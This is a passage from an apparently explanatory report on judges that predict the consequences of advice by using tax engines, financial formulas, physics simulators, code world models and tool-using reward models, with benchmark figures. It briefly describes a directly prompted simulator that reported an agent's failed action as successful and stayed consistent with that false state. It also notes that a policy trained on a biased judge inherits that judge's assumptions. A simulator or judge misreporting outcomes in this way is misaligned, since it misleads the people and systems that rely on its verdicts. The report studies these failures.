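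The assumption that treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike is often false, because doctors decide who gets which treatment. If doctors in the original study watched diabetic patients closely and treated them early, the score would understate how dangerous diabetes is without that care. A judge that used the score to evaluate advice to skip check-ups would underestimate the harm. This is a serious weakness for a consequence judge, because bad advice often tells people to depart from the care that past patients received.

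A score is also valid only for patients like those in the original study, so Jin and colleagues have the model check eligibility first. In their emergency department test, physicians judged that about one in ten of the selected patients were ineligible.

If a risk estimate is calibrated, it limits what a simulator can plausibly predict, even if it doesn't give the effect of the advice. Calibrated means that about 6 in 100 people who get an estimate of 6% go on to have the event. If the risk at the woman's score is 6.1% and the judge samples 100 rollouts of her first year without the drug, about six should include a stroke. If 40 do, the simulator overestimates the risk, and if none do across several hundred, it underestimates it. The risk also caps the effect. Since p₁ can't be less than zero, stopping the drug can't raise the risk by more than p₀, or 6.1 strokes per 100 patients a year.

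The reply works well for advice close to ordinary care, where past patients are a reasonable guide. It lets a judge reject some predictions without knowing exactly what the drug does, although the language model still has to accept and use the figure. The cap is most useful when the risk is small, and it rules out very little when p₀ is 60%.

However, the limit is only as accurate as the inputs to the score. If the earlier stroke were missing from her record, the judge would expect a new stroke in about six of 100 rollouts. A simulator that used the old hospital letter and produced twelve would be right, but the judge would mark it down for exaggerating.

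## What do financial and scientific models add?

A stroke score describes past patients, so a judge has to work out separately what would happen with and without a drug. Tax is simpler because the law sets what a person owes for any combination of income, family and deductions, including ones the person has never had. A judge can therefore run a tax engine, a program that encodes the law, once as if the person followed the advice and once as if they didn't. The difference between the two results is the effect of the advice on the person's taxes.

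Suppose a chatbot advises a single parent to take extra shifts worth $6,000 a year. A tax and benefit engine might calculate, to use invented figures, that she would pay $1,100 more in tax and lose $3,400 in benefits, leaving her $1,500 better off. But if the shifts require another $2,000 of childcare, she ends up $500 worse off. The engine can calculate the tax and benefit changes exactly, but it can't predict whether she will need the childcare.

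### Taxes: the law fixes the answer

Without a tax engine, models from 2025 were poor at calculating tax returns. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the complete inputs for 51 invented US tax returns. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on 32% of the returns, or on 52% if errors of up to $5 a line were allowed. Bock and colleagues work for a tax software company, and they scored the models against returns that the company's engine had verified, so the engine's score is 100% by construction.

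Some of the errors would matter little to a consequence judge. On a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates to each slice of income:

16,550 × 10% + 9,450 × 12% = 2,789

The official instructions require people with incomes under $100,000 to look up their tax in a printed table, which gives $2,792. A $3 error makes a tax return incorrect but wouldn't change whether advice is judged good or bad. The models also made mistakes about who qualifies for a tax credit, which could easily change that judgment.

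*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to build the engine. A model reads a tax form and its instructions and writes one small function for each cell. The system runs the functions on example returns from an open-source tax program, compares every cell with the expected value, and has the model rewrite any function whose output doesn't match. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on returns from *TaxCalcBench* that it had never processed. The table gives the percentage of returns for 2025 that were entirely correct.

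| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Model with web search | 66.0 | 64.0 | 48.0 |
| Program written in one pass | 95.0 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Program the model debugged as a whole | 100.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Program repaired cell by cell | 100.0 | 85.0 | 72.5 |

The rows may not cover the same returns. Scores in the first two rows are all multiples of 2%, and scores in the others are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that models were tested on 50 returns without a program and 40 with one. But this difference can't fully explain GPT-6's gain. With web search it got 33 of 50 returns right, so it can't have scored above 82.5% on any 40 of them.

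A perfect score on these returns doesn't make the program correct for every taxpayer. The example returns used for repairs covered only 44% of the program's branches (the alternative paths through the rules), and the test returns covered about 73%. Han, Takashima and colleagues compared 50 of the cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the human-written versions. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs that produced different results for the other seven. Six of those differences were the model's mistakes. In the seventh, the human-written program gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance when the instructions specify $200,000. A judge that relied on this program would misjudge advice to those taxpayers in the same way each time.

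### Translating the case

Even with a perfect engine, the language model has to describe the person's situation in terms the engine accepts. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this on 100 invented cases covering nine sections of the US tax code. In the first condition, the model read the law and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated the law and the case into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a Prolog engine computed the answer. In the third, researchers had already encoded the law by hand, so the model only had to translate the facts of the case. The table shows how many answers were correct to the nearest dollar.

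| Model | Model alone | Model encodes law and facts | Hand-encoded law, model encodes facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 39 | 87 |
| OpenAI o3 | 56 | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 53 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 11 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 38 | 40 |

The hand-encoded law helped every model except DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to produce long chains of reasoning and gave no usable answer in 44 cases. Part of the gain comes from examples, because in the last condition the models also saw five similar cases that people had already translated.

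Jurayj and colleagues counted correct answers and also estimated what errors and unanswered cases would cost. Overstating the tax costs the taxpayer the amount overpaid. Understating it by a large amount brings a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, and an unanswered case costs $270, the average price of filing a return. With the hand-encoded law, GPT-4.1 got 87 cases right at an average cost of $248 per case. When the system accepted an answer only if two separate attempts agreed, it got 81 right at an average cost of $40. The $248 figure is very uncertain, because a few large errors account for most of it. Still, this kind of cost is a better measure of advice than the share of exact answers, since one error of $20,000 can do more harm than 50 errors of $10.

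In those tests, the model received all the facts it needed. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, withholds some of them, so the agent has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the question asked. DAPLab used an engine of 3,142 rules to produce the correct returns for 55 cases, but the agents had only official guidance and a blank workbook. Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every key field right (64.0% of cases), and Claude Fable 5.1 most often got the final outcome right (81.8%). A consequence judge usually sees a finished conversation and has nobody to ask, so it would have to estimate the missing facts or report a range.

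### Benefits and eligibility

Eligibility rules often contain exceptions to exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on 225 such scenarios about immigration, insurance and an invented law on spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. It then failed the other seven in all 70 repeated attempts, so sampling more answers would not have helped. When a prompt warned it about the problem, it rejected four eligible cases instead of seven, but also wrongly accepted 20 ineligible ones.

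Simpson and colleagues sell a rules engine, and its perfect score means only that it applies its own rules consistently. Their most useful finding for consequence judges is that most of the model's failures had disappeared by April, although its name hadn't changed. This was an improvement, but a developer who trains a policy on such a judge could find the standard shifting during training, whereas a rules engine changes only when someone edits its rules.

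PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, publishes free models of the US and UK tax and benefit systems that calculate a household's net income under current law or a proposed reform. In its *PolicyBench* benchmark, language models estimate taxes and benefits for households from survey data without any tools. This measures how much language models need a tool like PolicyEngine's, but not how much using one improves their estimates. The reference answers are PolicyEngine's own outputs, which it describes as "not administrative truth", so a high score shows agreement with its calculations, which may differ from what an agency would pay.

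Search is a weaker substitute for an engine. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which asks about SNAP, the US food assistance programme, the best score in October 2026 was 76.93%.

All of these tests check a calculation or the application of a rule. None follows a real household to see whether the predicted income arrived, partly because people respond to taxes and benefits. *The impact of the pandemic of Covid-19 on child poverty* (2023), a study of North Macedonia, uses a static model, which assumes that work, childcare and saving stay the same when taxes and benefits change. Such a model would rule out the possibility that the single parent turns down the shifts once she learns that she keeps only a quarter of the pay.

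Some economic models include such choices, but then they are no longer exact. *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (2025) compares its predictions with actual public spending. It underestimates spending on housing benefit by 480 million euros and overestimates spending on sickness benefit, probably because the model doesn't fully capture who claims it. This tests predictions against real outcomes, though for a whole country and without a language model.

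In *HouseholdBench* (2026), language models predict survey respondents' answers about how changes in benefits and taxes would affect their own households over the next 12 months. Respondents' expectations are useful evidence about how they will respond to the changes, but may differ from what happens to them.

### Finance: exact formulas, assumed returns

Tax law fixes the numbers that a tax engine uses. A financial formula is just as exact, but some of its inputs describe the future. The earlier debt example was easier because a contract set the loan's rate, whereas investment advice usually depends on a rate of return that nobody knows yet.

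Suppose someone has $20,000 to put away for ten years. A savings account guarantees 5% a year, and a chatbot recommends a fund of company shares instead. The account will be worth

20,000 × 1.05¹⁰ = $32,578

The same formula gives the fund's average final value for any assumed average return. The table also shows how often the savings account would beat the fund. This estimate assumes that yearly returns are independent, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 17 percentage points, and that the fund's growth follows a lognormal distribution, a common simplification.

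| Assumed average return on the fund | Average final value | Median final value | Futures in which the account wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $29,600 | $25,900 | 67% |
| 6% | $35,800 | $31,500 | 53% |
| 8% | $43,200 | $38,200 | 37% |

The chatbot's advice looks bad if shares return 4% and good if they return 8%. If the language model habitually assumes 8%, a policy trained on its judgments will learn to recommend shares to people who ask this question, regardless of actual returns.

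In the middle row, the fund is worth $3,200 more than the account on average, because a few very good decades raise its average, but the account is worth more in slightly more than half of the futures. A judge that averages the money across its rollouts would therefore approve the advice, while one that compares the two choices in each rollout and takes a majority vote would reject it. The fund's average return has to be above 5% for the fund to be worth more on average, and above about 6.3% for it to be worth more in most futures. The judge can calculate both thresholds without knowing the future, and reporting them would be more honest than choosing one return and presenting the result as the outcome.

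Corporate finance has the same difficulty, often in a more extreme form. A standard formula values a business at

value = C / (r − g)

where C is next year's cash flow, r is the return investors require and g is the yearly growth of the cash flow. With C at $1 million and r at 8%, the business is worth $16.7 million if it grows by 2% a year and $20 million if it grows by 3%. If a chatbot advises the owner to reject an offer of $18 million, one percentage point of assumed growth decides whether that was good advice.

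Tools help more with the parts of finance that are matters of record. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese professional exams, includes an accounting question that Claude Fable 5 got wrong in all three attempts without tools because it relied on rules from before a March 2026 amendment. With tools, it retrieved the law in force on the exam's date and answered correctly every time. Because the question has a settled answer, this is evidence that tools help with current rules, not that they help predict returns. A judge predicting ten years ahead also has to allow for future amendments.

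### Physics: the outcome follows from the set-up

A physics simulator calculates how objects move from their positions, masses and the forces on them. Like a tax engine, it can simulate both futures. The language model has to give it a correct description of the situation, but everyday questions seldom include all the necessary details.

Suppose a chatbot tells a driver that 40 metres is enough to stop behind a stationary queue at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The stopping distance is

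d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². With a reaction time of one second and friction of 0.7, typical of a dry road, the car stops in 28 metres. If the road is wet and friction is 0.4, it needs 38 metres. If the driver also takes half a second longer to react, it needs 45 and hits the queue. The mechanics are the same in all three cases. What changes the verdict is the state of the road, which the conversation may not mention, and the driver's behaviour, which mechanics doesn't cover.

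Mind's Eye (Liu et al., 2022) is an early system of this kind. It turns a question for a language model into simulation code, runs the code in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and adds the result to the model's input before the model answers. Its test set covers six simple scenes, such as free fall and an object sliding on a slope. The simulator runs once per question, so a mistake in the set-up leads to a wrong answer unless the model detects that the result is odd.

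In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) instead let seven models run a series of experiments. They built 105 MuJoCo scenes, left out some of the necessary quantities, and gave the models 26 tools for pushing objects, advancing time and taking measurements. A model might have to identify which of several spheres is hollow by watching them roll, or estimate friction by tilting a slope until an object slides. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 67%. Models did best on simple qualitative questions, answering up to 80% correctly, but most scored below 30% on the hardest single-concept category, where each measurement depends on the one before.

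Chan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor procedure, such as answering too early or ignoring the simulator's output, and less to gaps in the models' knowledge of physics. The models couldn't have answered most of these questions from memory, so the scores measure how well they use a simulator, not how much it adds. The correct answers also came from the simulator, so the test rewards predicting MuJoCo's behaviour. That is very close to predicting real behaviour for spheres on a slope, but it would be less close for a car on a wet road.

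There is some evidence that AI models need this help. *PhysMind* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a scene from video as a program, then runs the program to answer questions about what will happen or what would have happened otherwise. On scenes of objects colliding, sliding and bouncing, the large vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the baselines, scored 48.96% without the system, the same as random guessing.

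The simulator's output can be hard to use because it is often a long list of positions and speeds at each instant. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) builds on evidence that language models reason better about events, such as one object hitting another, than about raw numbers. It uses learned code to detect those events and passes them to the model. In the driver example, "the car hits the queue" is more useful to the judge than several hundred coordinates.

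### Chemistry: when the theory has to be approximate

Mechanics is close to complete for cars and spheres. Chemistry has exact equations for the behaviour of electrons, but solving them is practical only for very small molecules, so simulators use approximations. Small errors can then have large effects on how fast a reaction goes. The rate is roughly proportional to

exp(−E / RT)

where E is the energy barrier that molecules must cross, T the temperature and R a physical constant. At room temperature, an error of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in E changes the predicted rate by a factor of ten. Errors of that size are common in the cheaper methods.

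Suppose a chatbot says that a home-made cleaning solution keeps for a year, and the simulator also estimates a year, but its estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The solution could keep for anywhere from five weeks to ten years. Even if the language model described the ingredients, temperature and container perfectly, the judge couldn't tell whether the advice was safe. A measured shelf life for a similar solution would be better evidence than the simulation.

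## Can the judge run the consequences as code?

Tax engines and physics simulators are programs that people built in advance. For most advice there is no such program, but a language model can write one for the case at hand. The result is a code world model, a program that holds the state of the simulated world and computes how each action changes it. The language model writes the program, uses it, or both. For the household with the consolidation loan, the state would include what the household owes on the loan and on its cards, and each run of the program would move the state forward by one month.

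### The parts of a code world model

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, define a world model of this kind as

W = (S, A, s₀, τ, {(oᵢ, wᵢ)}, I)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the household's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states, each a record of named values | Month, loan balance, card balance, card limit, money paid so far |
| A | The available actions | Make the month's payments, charge a purchase, close the cards |
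| s₀ | The starting state | $20,800 on the loan, nothing on the cards, a $20,000 card limit |
| τ | The transition program, which turns a state and an action into the next state | Add a month's interest, subtract the payment |
| oᵢ, wᵢ | Objectives and their weights | Money paid and debt still owed, both with negative weights |
| I | Invariants, conditions that must hold on every reachable state | The card balance never exceeds the limit |

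The transition program is deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. An illegal action, such as charging a purchase to a closed card, changes nothing. The state includes a seed, a number from which the program derives its random draws, so anyone can replay a run exactly. The score of a step is the weighted sum Σ wᵢoᵢ. The judge's scoring step therefore also runs as code, although someone still has to choose the weights.

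A person declares everything except τ and writes the rules in plain language. A language model turns the rules into the program. Schwoebel and colleagues' system, OpenWorld, accepts the program if it has the required form and runs on a set of test states without breaking an invariant. A second model can compare the program with the rules. The definition requires the invariants to hold on every state the program can reach, but OpenWorld checks them only on the test states.

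### Errors over many steps

Suppose a language model simulates the household directly, one month at a time, and makes a mistake in any given month with probability ε. The probability that t months are all correct is

(1 − ε)ᵗ

With ε at 1%, the model has a 55% chance of simulating all 60 months of the loan without a mistake. A program with the right rules makes no mistakes, however long the loan runs. If one of its rules is wrong, it repeats the mistake every month, but a person can find that rule by reading the code.

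Schwoebel and colleagues tested this on three small worlds they wrote: a software project with a backlog and bugs, a shared orchard, and a clinic's queue of patients. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote a program for each world from its rules. The model also predicted each next state directly from the same rules. Each method simulated eight sequences of 20 steps per world.

| World | Program: sequences exactly right | Direct prediction: sequences exactly right | Average step of first mistake, direct prediction |
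|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 11.2 |
| Software project | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.4 |
| Patient queue | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.0 |

These differences affected decisions too. In the software project, a planner that used the program to look three steps ahead scored 7.5, the same as one that used the true rules. A planner that looked two steps ahead through direct predictions scored 0.0, below the 3.8 for acting at random. Some of that failure came from predictions that the system couldn't read and treated as "no change".

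Code would help a judge built on a current model less than these results suggest, because a larger model would make fewer mistakes per step. The results also come from simple worlds. When Schwoebel and colleagues increased the number of interacting rules, Qwen2.5-7B's programs became much less accurate.

| Interacting rules | Test transitions correct |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 12 | 25% |
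| 16 | 15% |

A household budget with wages, rent, benefits, interest and fees would easily have more than eight rules. Current models can probably handle far more rules than Qwen2.5-7B can, as the tax programs in *Law And Order* suggest. But the models that wrote those programs were translating a complete set of official instructions, and no one has written such instructions for how a household behaves.

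### Dividing the work between code and the language model

Because few situations fit entirely into code, simulators usually split the work, and each way of splitting it prevents different errors.

In the most restrictive division of labor, the code sets the state and the language model only supplies the wording. For the household, the program would compute that about $9,700 remains on the loan after three years, and the model would describe the household's life at that point. The recorded debt can't drift, however long the story gets. The 24 exact sequences above are good evidence for keeping the state in code, because a program held the whole state there too. The remaining errors are in the description, which can include a job loss or a new car that the state has no field for.

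A second division of the work uses rules for predictable actions and the language model for everything else. UI-Simulator, by Wang and colleagues, takes this approach. It stores a page as a list of elements with positions and shows the agent only those inside the visible window. Rules handle actions with a fixed effect, such as scrolling. Scrolling only moves the window, so scrolling down and back up can't change the page. When an action opens a new page, the language model writes a one-line overview, then a free draft, then a structured version with positions. These pages can contain any kind of error that language models make.

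Wang and colleagues mainly measured how well agents trained in the simulator perform on real tasks, not how often its pages match real ones. Llama-3-8B completed 2.34% of the WebArena tasks before training and 6.28% after training on simulated pages, but only 4.31% when the same method collected its training data on the real websites. One reason they give is that searches on the real sites often found nothing, which made for poor training examples, whereas the simulator could always supply results. Always supplying results helps an agent learn, but it would be a serious fault in a consequence judge, which may need to predict that a search will find nothing.

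In a third design, the language model updates a typed state, a record in which every field has a fixed kind of value. *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a computer desktop this way to train a guard that corrects an agent's unsafe plans. The state lists the open windows and the files. A file stays in the state until something explicitly deletes it, and only one window can be active at a time. Zhang and colleagues adopted this structure because simulators that rely on a language model alone lose track of existing files or invent new ones.

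The typed state prevents that kind of forgetting, but it doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right change. If the model deletes the wrong file or records a failed download as complete, the resulting state is still well formed. The guard reduced the unsafe rate of ByteDance's UI-TARS agent from 66.5% to 13.0% in tests outside the simulation. This is evidence that the simulated data was useful for training, but it doesn't measure how often a simulated desktop behaves like a real one.

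### Proposing a change and having a program check it

The fourth design separates proposing a change from making it. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Trace2Env to simulate software that is no longer available, using records of past sessions. A language model first turns the records into a "worldbook", a reference work that contains the possible actions, the fields of the state, examples from the records, and rules with links to the sessions that support them.

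At each step, the language model reads what it needs and submits a proposal with several parts:

- typed changes to named fields, such as adding 500 to a balance
- the text that the agent will see
- the rules it applied and the records it relied on
- an uncertainty field for anything it could not establish

A runtime, which is ordinary code, then tries the changes on a copy of the state. It checks that the fields exist and are allowed to change, that the values have the right type, that the changes match any rule the model claims to have applied, and that they don't break any constraints. If a proposal fails, the runtime discards the changes but keeps the text, so the agent can read about a change that was never made to the state.

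For the household, a proposal might add $500 to the card balance, cite the card's terms for the interest, and enter "whether the household would spend this much" in the uncertainty field. The runtime would accept it because $500 is within the limit. Long and colleagues instruct the model to write plausible content when it can't know the real content, and to record this in the uncertainty field, which is more honest than inventing it silently. But the runtime's checks don't use the field, so it would help a consequence judge only if the scoring step used it, for example to widen the range of outcomes.

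With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, Trace2Env predicted the next screen or message more accurately than an ordinary prompt did. Its predictions averaged 75.9 out of 100 across seven environments, as graded by a language model, compared with 69.5 for the ordinary prompt. It still made many errors, and on terminal sessions the score for factual accuracy rose only from 41.7 to 50.5.

Long and colleagues also had an agent complete whole tasks inside the simulation, then replayed its actions in the real environment. They used 100 tasks from ALFWorld and 40 from ScienceWorld. When the agent worked directly in the real environments, it solved 93% of the ALFWorld tasks and 85% of the ScienceWorld tasks.

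| Environment | Simulator | Solved in simulation | Solved on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Direct prompting | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| ScienceWorld | Direct prompting | 92.5% | 45% |
| ScienceWorld | Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table. It typed a "put" command, which the game doesn't accept. The directly prompted simulator reported that the box was on the table and stayed consistent with this mistake until the agent had apparently finished. On replay, the agent was still holding the first box. Trace2Env correctly reported that nothing happened. The agent then asked for help, found the "move" command and completed the task. A judge relying on the first simulator would have approved a plan that fails at its first placement, and the simulator's consistency would have made the error harder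 to notice.

The typed state may not explain most of the system's performance. When Long and colleagues put the worldbook into an ordinary prompt, with no runtime, the average score was already 74.4. On terminal sessions, removing state tracking from the full system lowered the score by only about one point, with a standard error of 0.8. The state probably matters more over many steps, but the replay tests compared only the complete system with direct prompting, so they can't separate the state's effect from that of the recorded examples.

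### What invariants miss

Running a program shows what its rules imply, but not whether they describe the world. Schwoebel and colleagues note that their own checks establish only that a program respects its invariants. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model repaired the programs that the checks had rejected. All eight programs then passed, but they got only 65% of the test transitions right.

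An invariant may rule out very little, as the household's loan shows. Suppose the program has the household charge $500 a month to its cards after taking the loan and pay only the interest. If the model leaves the card limit out of the program, the balance reaches $30,000 after five years, and checking the invariant on that limit catches the mistake. But the three programs below all satisfy that invariant. They use the earlier figures of a $14,300 saving before any new borrowing and 22% annual card interest.

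| Rule for using the cards after the loan | Card interest over five years | Net saving from the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses them | $0 | $14,300 |
| Charges $250 a month | $8,100 | $6,200 |
| Charges $500 a month up to the $20,000 limit | $14,500 | −$200 |

The arithmetic is exact in every row, because the program applies whichever rule the language model chose.

A judge could have the language model write the program many times and look for disagreements. Schwoebel and colleagues did this with 30 stored programs, and comparing each with the majority caught every error. They warn that the method fails when all the programs share a misreading. If the description of the household's case doesn't mention the cards, most of the programs may not use them.

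A wrong rule also does more damage in training than in a single verdict. Schwoebel and colleagues trained a model on simulated diagnoses from 256 invented medical specialties, then tested it on specialties it hadn't seen. With correct labels, it diagnosed 35% of the new cases correctly. As they replaced more of the labels with similar but wrong diseases, accuracy fell steadily to 19%, slightly below the 23% expected from guessing based only on how common each disease is.

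### Checking the program against records

A stronger check is to run the program on recorded states and actions and compare its output with the states that followed. This works well for software and games, which produce exact records in large numbers.

Even there, matching the records doesn't prove that a program has the right rules. Schwoebel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 recorded transitions from the software project without the rules. The programs it wrote were right on 43% of test cases, compared with 100% when it had the rules. A 30-billion-parameter model reproduced about 90% of the recorded transitions but got only 33% of the test cases right. In that project, the number of bugs added by shipping a feature depends on how much technical debt (extra work left by past shortcuts) has built up. The records came from random actions, which seldom produced enough debt to show the exact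 relationship.

A cruder method, which copied the most similar recorded transition, shows the same weakness. With 10,000 records, it reproduced all eight test sequences exactly, but it scored 30% on test cases that covered every branch of the rules. A judge that passed only the first kind of test could still be wrong about unusual advice.

The remedy is to choose which actions to record. In another experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues listed 108 candidate sets of rules and let an agent pick the actions that would best tell them apart. It identified the true set after 11.2 steps on average. Random actions never identified it in two of the five cases. In software, a tester can easily repeat such experiments by restoring a saved state and trying a different action, which is also what makes Long and colleagues' replay test possible.

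### Why such checks are scarce for human affairs

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models, sorts simulated worlds by the laws that constrain them. Digital worlds follow program semantics. In physical worlds, a calculation or simulator can often verify a transition, while scientific worlds usually need experiments because researchers only partly know the mechanisms. Social worlds depend on beliefs, goals and norms.

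The household belongs partly to the last group, where each of the checks above is weaker. Its invariants come from accounting and the card contract, and they limit what it can owe but don't determine what it will spend. A bank has records of other borrowers, but they omit much of the state, such as job security, so two households with identical balances can behave differently next month.

Nobody can return the household to the day of the advice and try the other option either. Researchers could randomly offer loans to many households and follow them for years. Such a trial would provide the best available evidence about the average effect, but not the next month's state for any one household.

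A program can include chance, which is more realistic than assuming every household follows the same rule. Schwoebel and colleagues had their system write programs for a queue in which a customer arrives with probability 0.3, and the accepted programs reproduced the intended distribution to within 1.2 percentage points. But the 0.3 was given in the rules, and someone would still have to supply the probability that the household goes back to using its cards.

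Code is still useful to the judge because it is fast enough to try many rules. In the software project, OpenWorld's program ran about 15,000 steps a second, compared with one step every three seconds for the language model. At that speed, a judge could simulate the loan with every monthly charge from zero to $1,000 and find that the saving disappears at about $490. It could then compare this figure with the household's recent card statements. If the household's card balance had been growing by $150 a month before the loan, continuing at that rate would leave a saving of about $9,400. The household might spend more once its cards are paid off, but it would have to more than triple its rate of borrowing before the loan became a mistake.

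## Do judges with tools reach better verdicts?

A program that simulates the loan correctly may not improve a consequence judge's verdicts. In the desktop experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, real screenshots of future states barely raised the success rate once the agent had a tutorial.

The usual way to test a judge is to show it two answers to the same question, one of them better by some agreed standard, and count how often it picks the better one. Guessing would score about 50%.

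### Training a judge to run code

Xu and colleagues released their code-running judge, TIR-Judge, in October 2025. They built it from Qwen3, an open-weight model, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and trained it on about 26,000 examples, each with a better answer and at least one worse one. Some examples came from people's preferences in general chat, safety and programming. For the rest, they had several open models solve problems with known solutions, or follow instructions that a program can verify, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones.

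In reinforcement learning, the judge writes eight judgments of each example. A judgment that earns reward R gets the advantage

A = (R − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of the eight judgments earns the full reward of 1, another reaches the right verdict with code that crashes and so earns only 0.1, and the other six are wrong. Their advantages are about 2.6, −0.1 and −0.4, so training slightly discourages the second judgment even though its verdict was right. For questions about general helpfulness, a correct judgment that used a calculator is in the same position whenever another attempt was right without one.

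The judge also needs some successful examples of tool use to start from. One version, TIR-Judge-Distill, first imitates about 10,000 correct judgments that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote with the help of code. TIR-Judge-Zero, which has no teacher, goes through a first round of reinforcement learning and then writes four judgments per example. For each example, Xu and colleagues keep one correct judgment whose code ran, preferring short ones with few tool calls. They fine-tune the original Qwen3 on the judgments they kept and repeat the cycle. TIR-Judge-Zero did about as well as TIR-Judge-Distill.

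The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of three 8-billion-parameter judges picked the right answer on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that tests whether judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Type of question | Qwen3, no tools | Qwen3 with code, no extra training | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions a program can verify | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Mathematics | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
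| Programming | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| Mixed academic subjects | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
| Average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |

Access to code made almost no difference on average until the model was trained to use it. On two other benchmarks, access without training made Qwen3 worse, by 8.8 points on following instructions and 5.9 points on judging programs. After training, the gains were large on questions that code can settle and small on others. Scores on graduate-level science rose by only 1.2 points, probably because a judge can't write a program to find out chemistry it doesn't know.

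In one published example, a user asked for a letter entirely in capitals with the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge used code to count 58 Os in the first answer and 60 in the second, found that only the first was all in capitals, and chose it. Qwen3 counted by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second answer on the grounds that 20 was more than 23.

Part of the overall gain comes from the training examples, not the tools. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with code switched off. The judge with code was better on reasoning and instruction following, but the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. A conversation about debt or medication looks more like chat than a math problem, so the gains from code may not carry over to advice, even when the advice depends on a calculation.

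Stronger models seem to gain less. Code raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE Correctness, mostly on instructions a program can verify, but lowered its scores on the other five benchmarks by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Gemini had no training on Xu and colleagues' examples, so these results don't show what training could add.

TIR-Judge also helped choose among a model's own answers. Xu and colleagues had other models write several answers to each problem and let the judge pick one. On competition mathematics and complex programming tasks, its picks were right 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points more often than those of RRM, a judge that reasons only in text.

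### The survey's side-by-side comparison

You et al. compared judges that gather evidence or run separate checks with judges that only reason. They used published scores where available and ran the published code to get the rest.

Besides TIR-Judge and VerifiAgent, the comparison includes three judges of the first kind. AgentRM, by Peng and colleagues, adds correctness checks to an ordinary preference model. It is not the computer-use judge of the same name by Cui and colleagues. Multi-Agent Verification has a language model check several aspects of an answer separately, without outside tools, and adds up the approvals. Themis is an early reward model that called calculators and other outside programs. The figures are again percentages.

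| Judge | Extra checking | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| AgentRM | Correctness checks | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Separate checks by a language model | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Chooses among tools | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Calculators and other programs | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
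| RRM | None | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | None | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | None | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scores 9.8 points higher than the best of the three judges that only reason, but every other judge with extra checking scores lower than all three. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scores a point lower than RM-R1. Themis does about as well as guessing on all three benchmarks and is now mainly of historical interest.

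The survey's JudgeBench score of 66.7 for TIR-Judge is probably a copying error. Its other two figures for TIR-Judge match those that Xu and colleagues report for TIR-Judge-Zero with 8 billion parameters, but they report a JudgeBench score of 72.0 for that judge. They report 66.7 for a 4-billion-parameter version that scores each answer separately. With 72.0, TIR-Judge would lead RM-R1 by 4.3 points instead of trailing it. But a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored 78.4 in the same tests, so a larger model that only reasons can make up for the lack of tools.

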